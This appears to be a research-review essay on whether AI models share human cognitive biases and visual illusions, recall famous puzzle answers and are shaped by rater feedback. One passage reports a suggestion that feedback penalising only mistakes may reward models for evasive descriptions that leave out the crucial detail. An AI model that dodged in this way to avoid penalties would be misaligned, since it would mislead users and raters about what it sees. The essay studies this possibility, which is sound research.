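A model that gets a classic puzzle wrong may not be making the same mistake people do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models, now long out of date, twelve tasks from psychology and ran each task ten times. The tasks included the Linda and Monty Hall problems and the hospital problem, which tests whether people take sample size into account. About 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one. The question is which hospital records more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. Many people expect no difference, but the small hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25, because small samples stray further from 50%.

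The researchers judged the reasoning as well as the answer. GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning in 69.2% of its responses. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error most often, in 21.7% of its responses, but it made other errors twice as often as that. The human error accounted for no more than about 37% of any model's wrong answers.

In one response to the Monty Hall problem, Llama 2 7B concluded that switching makes no difference, which is also the usual human answer. But it explained that the contestant loses by staying and wins by switching, so "the outcome is the same". A test that scored only the final answer, and not the reasoning, would have counted this response as an example of the human bias.

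These models often gave contradictory answers from one run to the next, and some of their mistakes reflect a general lack of ability more than any particular bias. In newer models too, a wrong answer on a bias test is weak evidence that the model learned the bias from people.

### Counterintuitive problems

Recent models rarely fail ordinary probability exercises. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without explicit reasoning. On 50 exercises from a university textbook, the 16 configurations averaged 0.96 out of 1. On 20 problems chosen because intuition tends to give the wrong answer, they averaged 0.59, and the best configuration, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, scored 0.84.

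The companion collection, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), gives the 20 problems in full. One has the same structure as the disease-test problem. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones, and a blindfolded man can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy. He takes an apple at random and announces that it is green. If he judged all 60 apples, he would on average correctly call 5.1 of the green ones green (0.85 × 6) and wrongly call 8.1 of the red ones green (0.15 × 54). The chance that his apple is green is therefore 5.1/13.2, or about 39%, although 85% is the tempting answer.

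Another problem is a disguised version of the Linda problem. Alice owns several cheerful, well-groomed dogs, and the question is whether her dog Hercules is more likely to be bad or to be bad but well groomed. As in the Linda problem, the single description must be at least as likely as the combined one.

The score of 0.59 doesn't mean that the models made human errors 41% of the time, because several of the problems need long calculations, and a model can make an arithmetic mistake without following any intuition. At least one problem also has two reasonable readings. In it, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees "that one of the two plants was a petunia". If Bob saw one particular plant, the chance that both are petunias is 50/100, which is the official answer. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the chance is 1/3.

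### A Monty Hall problem where staying is better

The collection's altered Monty Hall problem has a car behind one door and a sheep behind each of the other two. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep instead of the car. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both remaining doors have one. The contestant sees that this sheep is the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch?

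Imagine 300 games, in which the contestant's first pick is each of the three prizes 100 times:

| Behind the contestant's door | What the host can open | Games in which the ordinary sheep appears |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep (100 games) | Only the ordinary sheep | 100 |
| Ordinary sheep (100 games) | Only the golden sheep | 0 |
| Car (100 games) | Either sheep, at random | 50 |

The ordinary sheep appears in 150 games, and in 100 of those the golden sheep is behind the contestant's own door. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

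P(golden sheep behind own door, given ordinary sheep shown) = (1 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

So the contestant should stay, but Avena and colleagues report that several models answered "switch". The famous calculation is still correct that switching would win the car in the same 100 of the 150 games. A model that answers "switch" may have worked out or remembered how to win the car, but overlooked that this contestant does not want it.

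Human raters could make this mistake too. Someone who has learned the famous answer to the Monty Hall problem, "switch", may reject "stay" on altered versions where it is right. People new to the problem tend to reject "switch" even when it is right, so choosing raters who know the classic puzzles would correct the feedback on the original problem but could make it worse on altered ones.

### When a remembered answer looks like good judgement

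Avena and colleagues tested models on well-known paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same mathematics. The models were almost perfect on nearly all of the originals, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The true effect may be larger, because some of the stronger models identified the original paradox despite the disguise.

Jev is an extreme example. Imperatrice and colleagues tested it for the conjunction fallacy, the error people make in the Linda problem. It was right in all 500 responses to the original problem but wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version, where its average confidence was about 95%. A developer who tested only the original would have concluded that Jev doesn't commit the conjunction fallacy.

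The researchers then wrote 30 new conjunction problems. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses, always wrong on nine of the problems and always right on eleven. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove Jev had memorised the original problem. Its perfect record on some of the new problems suggests it can sometimes apply the rule, or at least that some wordings lead it to the right answer. Either way, its success on the famous version was little guide to how it would do on others.

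Better evidence of memorisation comes from making puzzles easier. Malek, Ge and colleagues changed a few words or numbers in 97 well-known puzzles to make each one trivial (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and every chameleon ends up maroon.

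All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the easy ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% and 62.9%. The researchers also changed the setting of 64 easy puzzles but kept the logic, turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. Every model they tested on these did better than on the easy versions that resembled the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 55% to 66%. The models could therefore follow the logic of some puzzles they got wrong when the wording was familiar.

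In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they tested eleven models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models often gave the stock solution where it no longer applied.

People make the opposite mistake. In *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), one riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days explains it. The researchers gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of 100 people a small subset of the questions.

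| | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version. People mostly got the altered riddles right, so the models' errors can't be a copy of how people handle them. The errors look more like an effect of learning from text in which a question that sounds like a riddle nearly always has a trick answer.

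A model can solve the standard problems by recalling their published answers, so success on them is poor evidence that it has overcome a human bias. If raters penalise the correct answer to a problem with no famous solution, the model has no memorised answer to fall back on. Testing the effect of feedback therefore requires new problems, including some where the counterintuitive answer is wrong.

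### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Psychologists often blame human biases on fast, intuitive judgement, so one might expect a model that reasons for longer to be less biased.

Kraishan found no sign that reasoning reduces bias on judgement questions. For each developer, the experiment compared a model that was reasoning with a matched one that wasn't. The size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 larger with reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), but this estimate is too uncertain to show that reasoning makes bias worse.

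Kraishan also set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the models' reasoning and measured how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, and the other two reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens, but the experiment doesn't show what several times as much reasoning would do.

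An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five vignettes that tested for it. The reduction averaged 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and could still be due to chance.

Reasoning seems to help models with counterintuitive mathematics. Seven of the eight models that Avena and colleagues tested did better on those problems with explicit reasoning. In Malek and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models solved about 60% to 74% of the easy puzzles, while the other models solved 18% to 49%. Some of that gap may come from the reasoning models being newer. The reasoning models also repeated the solution to the original puzzle fairly often, with o1 doing so on 22 of the 97 easy puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20.

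All nine models in the riddle experiment answered with extended reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show whether such reasoning would help. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested reasoning models on subtly altered elementary-school problems. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60%, and long reasoning didn't seem to help.

The results are probably mixed in part because reasoning helps most when there is something to calculate or check. In the apple problem, a model that writes out the numbers of red and green apples will probably notice that 85% can't be right. Developers can also train reasoning on such problems with verifiable rewards. But an advertising budget has no correct figure, so a model can reason at length from the anchor and never reach a step that exposes the mistake.

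A model can also start its reasoning from someone else's error. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the counterintuitive problems and presented it as the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% on average when they gave only the answer, and by 7% when they added a flawed justification of their own. Accuracy fell by 34% when the justification came from another model's failed attempt, and explicit reasoning gave no clear protection.

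### Errors and matters of taste

Whether an answer counts as a mistake depends on the standard the researchers apply. Knipper and colleagues illustrate framing with two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time, so choosing the second because "success" sounds better is an error for anyone who wants the best chance of survival.

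Another of their examples offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count the sure 100 as biased, because the gamble is worth more on average:

0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins

But probability theory doesn't require people to maximise their average winnings. Someone who needs exactly 100 coins for the bus home would be sensible to take them.

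Their example for representativeness is more doubtful still. One of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other a dress shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to pick the person in the shirt as the therapist, on the grounds that either is equally likely. Before anyone sees the clothes, that is true. But suppose that 60% of therapists and 20% of electricians wear dress shirts to work, while 40% of electricians and 5% of therapists wear overalls. The chance that the person in the shirt is the therapist is then

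(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.25 = 96%

These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion. Ignoring the clothes would be an error much like ignoring the base rate in the disease-test problem. So some of the high bias rates for representativeness may come from models that used the evidence sensibly.

Kraishan's loss-aversion score is open to a similar doubt. Kraishan notes that a chooser who cared only about average payoff would get the same strongly negative score. But if the two versions of the vignettes were equivalent, that chooser should answer both the same way and score zero. If Kraishan is right, the versions weren't equivalent, and the score may partly measure a preference for higher average payoffs.

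A judgement question with no single correct answer can still reveal a clear error if the answer changes with a cue that carries no information. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice, described a shoplifting case, and asked for a sentence between three and nine months. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months when the sum was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. In the experiment on legal professionals that inspired this test, the sentences rose from 5.28 to 7.81 months.

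The difference affects what a model should learn from raters. If most raters prefer the sure 100 coins, that may be evidence of what people want, and a model that advises them should take it into account. But a majority preference for the feminist bank teller is no evidence about which statement is more probable.

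## Visual illusions in vision-language models

Illusions avoid the main difficulty with judgement questions because anyone can check with a ruler whether two lines are equally long, or with a colour picker whether two squares are equally grey. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. If its output describes square A in the checker shadow illusion as darker than square B, there are at least three possible reasons.

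The network's processing of the image may distort the comparison. A network that has learned to discount shadows might represent B as lighter than A, much as human vision does. Its answer should then depend on the inducing elements, the parts of the picture that cause the illusion. Reversing these elements should reverse the illusion, and removing them should eliminate it. The illusion should also appear in unfamiliar pictures and in networks that have never been trained on human feedback.

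Alternatively, the model may recognise a famous illusion and repeat what people usually write about it. It should then give the same answer for any picture that resembles the famous one, including a copy edited to remove the effect.

Or feedback may have taught the model to say what people say. If so, the model should give the human answer more often after preference training than before, especially if raters judged pictures like these. Tests on finished models can only show whether the other two explanations are enough.

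### New drawings of old illusions

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 25 illusions from scratch, varying their colours, sizes and layout. Each illusion had three versions: the normal illusion, one with the inducing elements reversed, and a control without them. For the Müller-Lyer figure, reversing means swapping the arrowheads between the two lines. Watanabe made four drawings of each version, for a total of 300 images.

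Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. The neutral question about the Müller-Lyer lines was "Which line looks longer?" At other levels, Watanabe warned the model not to be fooled by appearances, told it that the picture was an illusion, or named the illusion or its type. The last level included a true statement: "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" Another level included a false statement, and another asked for the physical fact with "Which line is actually longer?"

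In October 2026, Watanabe tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (reasoning before the answer) turned on and off. Watanabe asked each question in three wordings, 16 times per wording, which gave 460,800 answers.

| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after being told the truth | Direction measure D, after being told the truth |
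|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

Sonnet almost never gave the illusion answer when asked about the physical fact, but it usually did when asked about appearance, even right after reading that the lines were equal. Naming the illusion made no difference, and only the warning reduced illusion answers to the questions about appearance.

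The answers about appearance aren't mistakes. Only the factual question calls for a correct divergence, and Sonnet passed it almost perfectly.

The share of illusion answers can mislead, because the words "Even so, which line looks longer?" invite the model to name a line, and it may simply prefer the word "top". Watanabe's direction measure corrects for this. It uses only the 13 illusions where the model chooses between two sides, and only the answers that name a side:

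D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

Suppose a model is given the normal and reversed drawings 100 times each, and answers "top" 80 times and "same" 20 times for both. The illusion favours the top line in the normal drawing and the bottom line in the reversed one, so 80 of the model's 160 "top" or "bottom" answers match the illusion, and D is 0.5. If it answers "top" 80 times for the normal drawing and "bottom" 80 times for the reversed one, D is 1. A value above 0.5 therefore means the answers tend to follow the inducing elements.

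For Haiku without thinking, D was close to 0.5, so its choice of side had little to do with the illusion. For Sonnet with thinking, after the model was told the truth, D was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96). On the checker shadow, D was 1.00, so whenever Sonnet named a square, it named the one people would.

The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of "yes" answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. In the Hering illusion, two straight lines look bowed because other lines fan out behind them. Sonnet with thinking scored 0.89 on it after being told the truth, so its answers depended heavily on the fan of lines. Across both types of question, 16 of the 25 illusions affected Sonnet with thinking in a way that depended on the picture.

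The models showed clear signs of recall on five figures. The Fraser spiral is a set of separate circles that looks like a spiral because the circles are made of twisted cords. Watanabe's control had no twist, but the models called it a spiral almost every time. The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern are still images that seem to move, and the models said that the controls for both were moving or shimmering. In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle between three notched discs. The triangle disappears when the notches are turned outwards, but the models reported one in at least 90% of cases.

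The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, is a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. Both models said that the control was rotating too. Sonnet with thinking also named the direction of rotation correctly on the illusion images, with a D of 0.99 on the neutral question. Haiku chose the same direction whatever the picture showed, so its answer came from the figure's overall shape. Sonnet may have used both the shape and the details.

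Sonnet's responses to Watanabe's false statements also suggest that the picture influenced its answers. On the controls, about 84% of Sonnet's side answers matched the statement about which line was longer. On the illusion images, where the statement always contradicted the illusion, most side answers went against the statement.

At least for most of the illusions, these results rule out a model that only repeats a fixed answer for each figure, but a more flexible kind of recall is still possible. Sonnet might identify the line with the reversed arrowheads and repeat the common human judgment that it is longer, without any distortion in its own processing. Watanabe accepts that the data can't distinguish this from an illusion in the network.

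The near-perfect factual answers have a similar weakness. The illusion images always showed equal lines, circles or greys, so a model that had memorised "the lines are actually equal" would have passed without looking closely. Watanabe did include real differences of 10% in some of the controls, and Sonnet noticed them about 99% of the time or more.

### When the lines really differ

To rule out a memorised "equal", researchers need illusion figures in which the lines really differ. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, made such figures for 27 illusions and tested 15 models, all older than Watanabe's. They kept the elements that induce the illusion but altered the lines, circles or colours to change the correct answer to questions such as "Are they equal?" They also made copies without the inducing elements. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question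 and its opposite.

| Model | Illusion figure, original | Illusion figure, altered | No inducing elements, original | No inducing elements, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% |

GPT-5 gave the same answer to the original illusions and to altered versions in which the lines were visibly different, so testing it only on the originals would wrongly suggest that it saw the lines accurately. Part of the problem was poor visual perception, because GPT-5 still missed about half of the differences without the inducing elements. Its miss rate was 48 percentage points higher when the familiar figure was present.

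Sun and colleagues compare the two effects by dividing the fall in accuracy on illusion figures by the fall on the copies without inducing elements. For GPT-5 the ratio is 87.3/44.3, or about 2, which they take as a sign of recall. For Opus 4.1 it is about 1, which they describe as competition between seeing and remembering. Low ratios are harder to interpret. Haiku 4.5 (0.23) did moderately well on all four kinds of picture, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B (0.13) failed most of them.

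The recalled answer in this experiment is the textbook one, that the lines are equal, whereas people usually make the mistake of judging them unequal. A rater judging by eye would wrongly penalise the textbook answer on the original figure but rightly penalise it on the altered one. Something similar happens with altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. So even raters who fall for an illusion can give useful feedback on pictures that only resemble it.

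The researchers then removed the shapes being compared. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. With the two central circles gone, GPT-5 still said every time that they were the same size, while the Claude and Qwen models never did. More of the models answered "equal" in a similar test with the Müller-Lyer arrowheads, but that result is weaker because the arrowheads still mark out two equal gaps without their lines.

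Another result suggests that recall may hide a real illusion. Sun and colleagues told the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge the size illusions only from the image. GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures rose from 2% to 66%, about the same as on altered figures without the inducing elements. But its accuracy on the original figures fell from 98% to 14%, while its accuracy on the originals without the inducing elements stayed at 100%.

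Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. If they are right, GPT-5's visual analysis usually failed on equal lines with arrowheads and never on those without, as we would expect if its processing produced an illusion. But GPT-5 may instead have recognised the figure and inferred from the instruction that the textbook answer wasn't wanted. GPT-5 was asked only whether the two things were equal, so the results don't show whether it erred in the same direction as people.

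Earlier work had also suggested that models recall familiar illusions. *IllusionBench+* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did well on classic illusions but worse on "trap" images that only looked like them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used altered versions of six illusions because good scores on the originals might reflect memory.

### Tools and altered pictures

A 2026 competition used pictures from Sun and colleagues' collection and barred entrants from retraining any model. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models simple tools for drawing lines, cropping, and placing parts of a picture side by side. Without the tools, the models were nearly perfect on the original illusions and did much worse than chance on the altered ones.

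With the tools, the models often produced good evidence and then gave answers that contradicted it. To check whether a line was straight, a model would draw a perfectly straight reference line in the right place. The original line visibly curved away from the reference, but the model often still answered that the original was straight.

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second in the competition, scoring 90.48% on 630 images. The team's program edited the pictures before passing them to the model. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, it kept only the two central circles, mirrored the left half of the picture and laid it over the right half, so that any difference in size left a visible ring. For other illusions, it drew reference lines or moved patches of colour onto a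 plain grey background.

An early version with simple preprocessing and prompts scored 56.67%, and better preprocessing raised this to 73.10%. The rest of the gain came when Zha and colleagues added a prompt for each type of illusion and took the majority of five answers from Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary tests on a small sample, voting improved accuracy by only 3.4 points over a single answer. Such a small gain makes sense if most errors were systematic.

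The final system scored 98.57% on the original illusions and 82.38% on the altered ones, so it was still somewhat biased towards the textbook answer. The prompts may have contributed to this bias, because the one for the Müller-Lyer figure instructed the model to answer "equal" unless the difference was dramatic.

The competition result doesn't show why the models failed on the unaltered pictures. Removing the surroundings makes a famous figure harder to recognise, but it also removes whatever might distort the processing. People also see that squares A and B match once a cover hides the rest of the checkerboard.

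### Where people do better

A model can also do badly on illusions without making human mistakes. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and strange images. People scored 93.30%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.23%, and random guessing would score about 29%.

People answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so the models' lower accuracy can't come from copying human errors. Some questions ask for a number hidden in a pattern of colours. About a quarter concern anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers, which models often describe as having five. Models make this mistake by relying on what is typical, and a rater who counts the fingers would correct it.

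Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step didn't improve its score, which was 55.0% without the request and between 54.3% and 54.9% with it. This fits the mixed results for reasoning on judgement questions, although the model is now well behind the best ones.

As a control, Hou and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4 Turbo without the pictures. It answered 88% of the questions about motion illusions correctly, presumably because it could guess that a printed image doesn't move. GPT-4o, which saw the pictures, scored 20% on the same questions. A high score on motion illusions may therefore reflect the wording of the questions more than the model's vision.

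### Illusions without human feedback

Wang and Wang blame the training data for the errors in their competition entry. Almost every Ebbinghaus figure on the internet is genuine, so a model can learn that anything with this appearance shows the illusion. They think it unlikely that models mainly inherit human perceptual weaknesses from human-written text, and give two reasons. Human illusions come from particular mechanisms in early vision, and a transformer that processes an image in patches doesn't obviously share them. Also, people can be fooled in either direction, depending on how the picture is drawn, while the models erred only towards saying that the illusion was present.

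The second reason fits the competition pictures, where the models' errors were unlike human ones, but not Sonnet 5.5, whose answers about appearance changed direction when Watanabe reversed the inducing elements. The first reason conflicts with experiments on simpler networks, in which the networks showed illusions without copying the human visual system in detail. Neither reason bears much on feedback, because a model doesn't need human-like vision to learn that raters prefer the answer "A is darker". Wang and Wang offer their account as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

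The older experiments are good evidence that illusions can arise without human feedback. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three small networks on ordinary photographs. One learned to remove random noise, one to sharpen blurred images and one to correct for the colour of the lighting. The researchers then gave the networks illusions in which identical grey patches look different because of their surroundings. They counted an illusion as reproduced if the patches in a network's output differed in the way people perceive them to.

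The noise-removing network reproduced four of the five grey illusions. The other two networks reproduced three and four, but reversed the human effect on one of the remaining figures. These networks had no language and had never received a human judgement about a picture. Their errors seem to be by-products of useful processing, which is also how Adelson explains the checker shadow. A follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019), suggests that any system that performs basic visual tasks in natural surroundings will show simple illusions, though its responses may differ considerably from people's.

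Motion illusions can arise in a similar way. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next frame of videos that Disney World visitors filmed with cameras on their caps. They then showed it the rotating snakes illusion as a series of identical still frames. The frames it predicted rotated slightly in the direction people see. It predicted almost no rotation for control pictures, which people see as still. The effect emerged only after about 400,000 frames of training. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, tested networks of this kind on 1,500 images and found that they clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary paintings and photographs.

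*Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2024) tested several vision-only networks, including a transformer that processes images in patches. Wang and Wang doubted that this design would show human-like illusions. The networks were trained on 6,000 pictures without illusions to judge which of two rectangles was darker, or whether they matched. They judged more than 95% of new pictures of this kind correctly, but were less accurate when the background created an illusion. This shows that surroundings can disturb the judgments of such networks, although a fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of human-like illusions than errors in the same direction as people's.

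These experiments show that illusions can arise without human feedback, but they don't rule out that feedback has an effect. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kubota and others, who trained networks directly on people's judgements of illusions. The networks reproduced the human errors and sometimes exaggerated them. So a network can learn an illusion from ordinary images or from human answers, and a finished vision-language model has learned from both.

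### A test before and after preference training

No published study appears to have tested the same vision-language model on illusions before and after preference training. Researchers do train such models on preferences, but usually to stop them from describing things that aren't in the picture. In *P²-DPO* (2026), for example, the preference pairs come from the model itself, and the tests cover invented details and degraded images.

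The closest experiment is by Mao and colleagues, who used direct imitation instead of preferences. They made 19,000 realistic images, half of them containing colour illusions, and checked with 241 people that the illusions worked. They then trained LLaVA-1.5, a small open vision-language model, to give the measured answer to questions about pixel values and the usual human answer to questions about human perception. For illusions caused by a contrasting background, the results were:

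| Question | Desired answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Based on pixel values" | The measured colours | 35% | 84% |
| "Based on human perception" | What people see | 37% | 79% |

A single model can therefore learn both the measured answer and the human one, and distinguish between them, when the training questions specify which to give. In a separate comparison, training only on measured answers worked better than training only on human ones. But the researchers chose the target answers themselves, whereas raters often have to guess which question they are answering.

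A proper test would start from an open model after instruction tuning. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) notes that vision-language models usually produce only short descriptive phrases before that stage, so starting any earlier would mix the effect of feedback with the model's new ability to answer questions. The researchers would make several copies of the model and train each on a different set of preferences:

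- choices by people who judge illusion pictures by eye
- choices between the same answers based on measurements of the pictures
- choices from an ordinary preference dataset with no special illusion questions

All the sets would need the same number of comparisons, and each training run would have to be repeated several times because chance differences between runs can be large. The illusion questions would have to ask explicitly about the physical fact, since "A" is the right answer to "Which looks darker?"

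The test pictures would combine the strengths of the two main studies above. Researchers would draw them from scratch and include reversed versions, versions without inducing elements, and illusion figures in which the lines or colours really differ. They would also keep some types of illusion out of training to check whether a model had only memorised an answer, such as "A is darker" for checkerboards. If the model began to make the human mistake on the types left out, it would have learned something more general, as Yudkowsky's argument about predictable errors suggests.

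The starting model also needs to make enough mistakes for a change to be visible. Suppose it gives the illusion answer to factual questions only 0.5% of the time, about as often as Sonnet 5.5, and 75% of raters choose that answer. By the earlier formula, training would raise the rate to about 4% at λ = 0.5 and about 29% at λ = 0.25. A test with a weak model or a few hundred questions could easily miss the rise to 4%, so researchers should compare the odds as well as the percentages.

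Free descriptions would be worth testing too. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe photographs that fool people at first sight, such as a van with a convertible painted on its side. Roughly 30% to 60% of the descriptions favoured neither the illusion nor the truth, and most of these left out the part of the picture that mattered. They suggest that feedback which only penalises mistakes may reward such evasive answers, but they didn't test this. Comparing a model's descriptions before and after feedback training could test it, provided that evasions are counted separately from wrong answers.

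If only the copy trained on choices people made by eye began giving the illusion answer to factual questions more often, the feedback would be the likely cause. The added errors should also switch direction when researchers reverse the elements that create the illusion. If all the copies kept the starting model's errors, those errors would have come from earlier training or from the way the network processes images. The copy trained on ordinary preferences matters most in practice. Developers' datasets may contain so few questions about illusions that the way raters see them hardly affects the result.

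## Which disagreements with people should be kept

When a model and most people give different answers to a yes/no question, only one side is right. A developer who knows roughly how accurate each side is on such questions can estimate how often the model will be right when they disagree, even without an answer key.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Let h be the share of questions that people answer correctly, and m the share that the model does. If their errors are independent, so that a question people get wrong is no more likely than any other to defeat the model, then

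P(model right, given disagreement) = m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m))

Suppose people are right 90% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, only the model is right on 95 (0.95 × 0.1 × 1,000) and only people are right on 45 (0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000). They disagree on 140 questions, and the model is right on about 68% of those. A model with 80% accuracy would disagree with people on 260 questions and be right on 80 of them, or about 31%. So even the 95% model, which is more accurate than people, is wrong in about a third of its disagreements with them, and the 80% model is wrong in most of its disagreements.

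People's accuracy has to be measured on the same kind of question as the disagreement. If people are 99% accurate, as they might be at naming the animal in a clear photograph, the model with 95% accuracy is right in only 16% of disagreements. On the Linda problem, where 15% of students chose correctly, even the model with 80% accuracy would be right in about 96% of disagreements.

Errors are rarely independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency, written κ:

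κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both sides are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is how often that would happen if their errors were independent. κ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. People's accuracy is 90% throughout the table.

| Model's accuracy | κ | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | Model right in disagreements | Both wrong, per 1,000 questions |
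|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 140 | 68% | 5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 70 | 86% | 40 |
| 80% | 0 | 260 | 31% | 20 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 130 | 12% | 85 |

When the model and people make many of the same errors, whichever is more accurate overall is right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. But a developer who checks only disagreements will miss the shared errors, including any that the model learned from human feedback.

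A κ of 0.5 is realistic for some visual tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate elements of a picture as belonging together. Pairs of people agreed with each other at an average κ of 0.49, and the strongest recent models agreed with a panel of ten people at 0.54 to 0.59.

On other tasks, the errors of people and models overlap little. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. People were right 64.8% of the time, and their errors were largely uncorrelated with the models'. The models never called a real photograph fake, so whenever a model answered "fake" and a person answered "real", the model was right. But the models caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators, so a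 "real" answer did little to rule out a fake from that generator. A developer therefore needs to know how reliable each answer is, as well as the model's overall accuracy.

Consulting several models helps less than one might hope. The four models in that study made strongly correlated errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap tends to be greater between more accurate models. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats it as a reason to check an official answer when models agree with each other against it. The researchers checked three disputed science questions by hand. One probably had a wrong official answer, one was ambiguous, and on the third the model had picked a tempting wrong option.

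### What experts find when they check

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured how often models are right when they contradict human labels. They combined the answers of four older language models on whether one text was factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the models' answer differed from the original label, without seeing either one. The models were right in about 28% of the disagreements on one dataset, 43% and 46% on two others, and 62% on the fourth. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two-thirds of the disagreements. The researchers didn't recheck examples where the models agreed with the label, so they couldn't have found errors the two shared.

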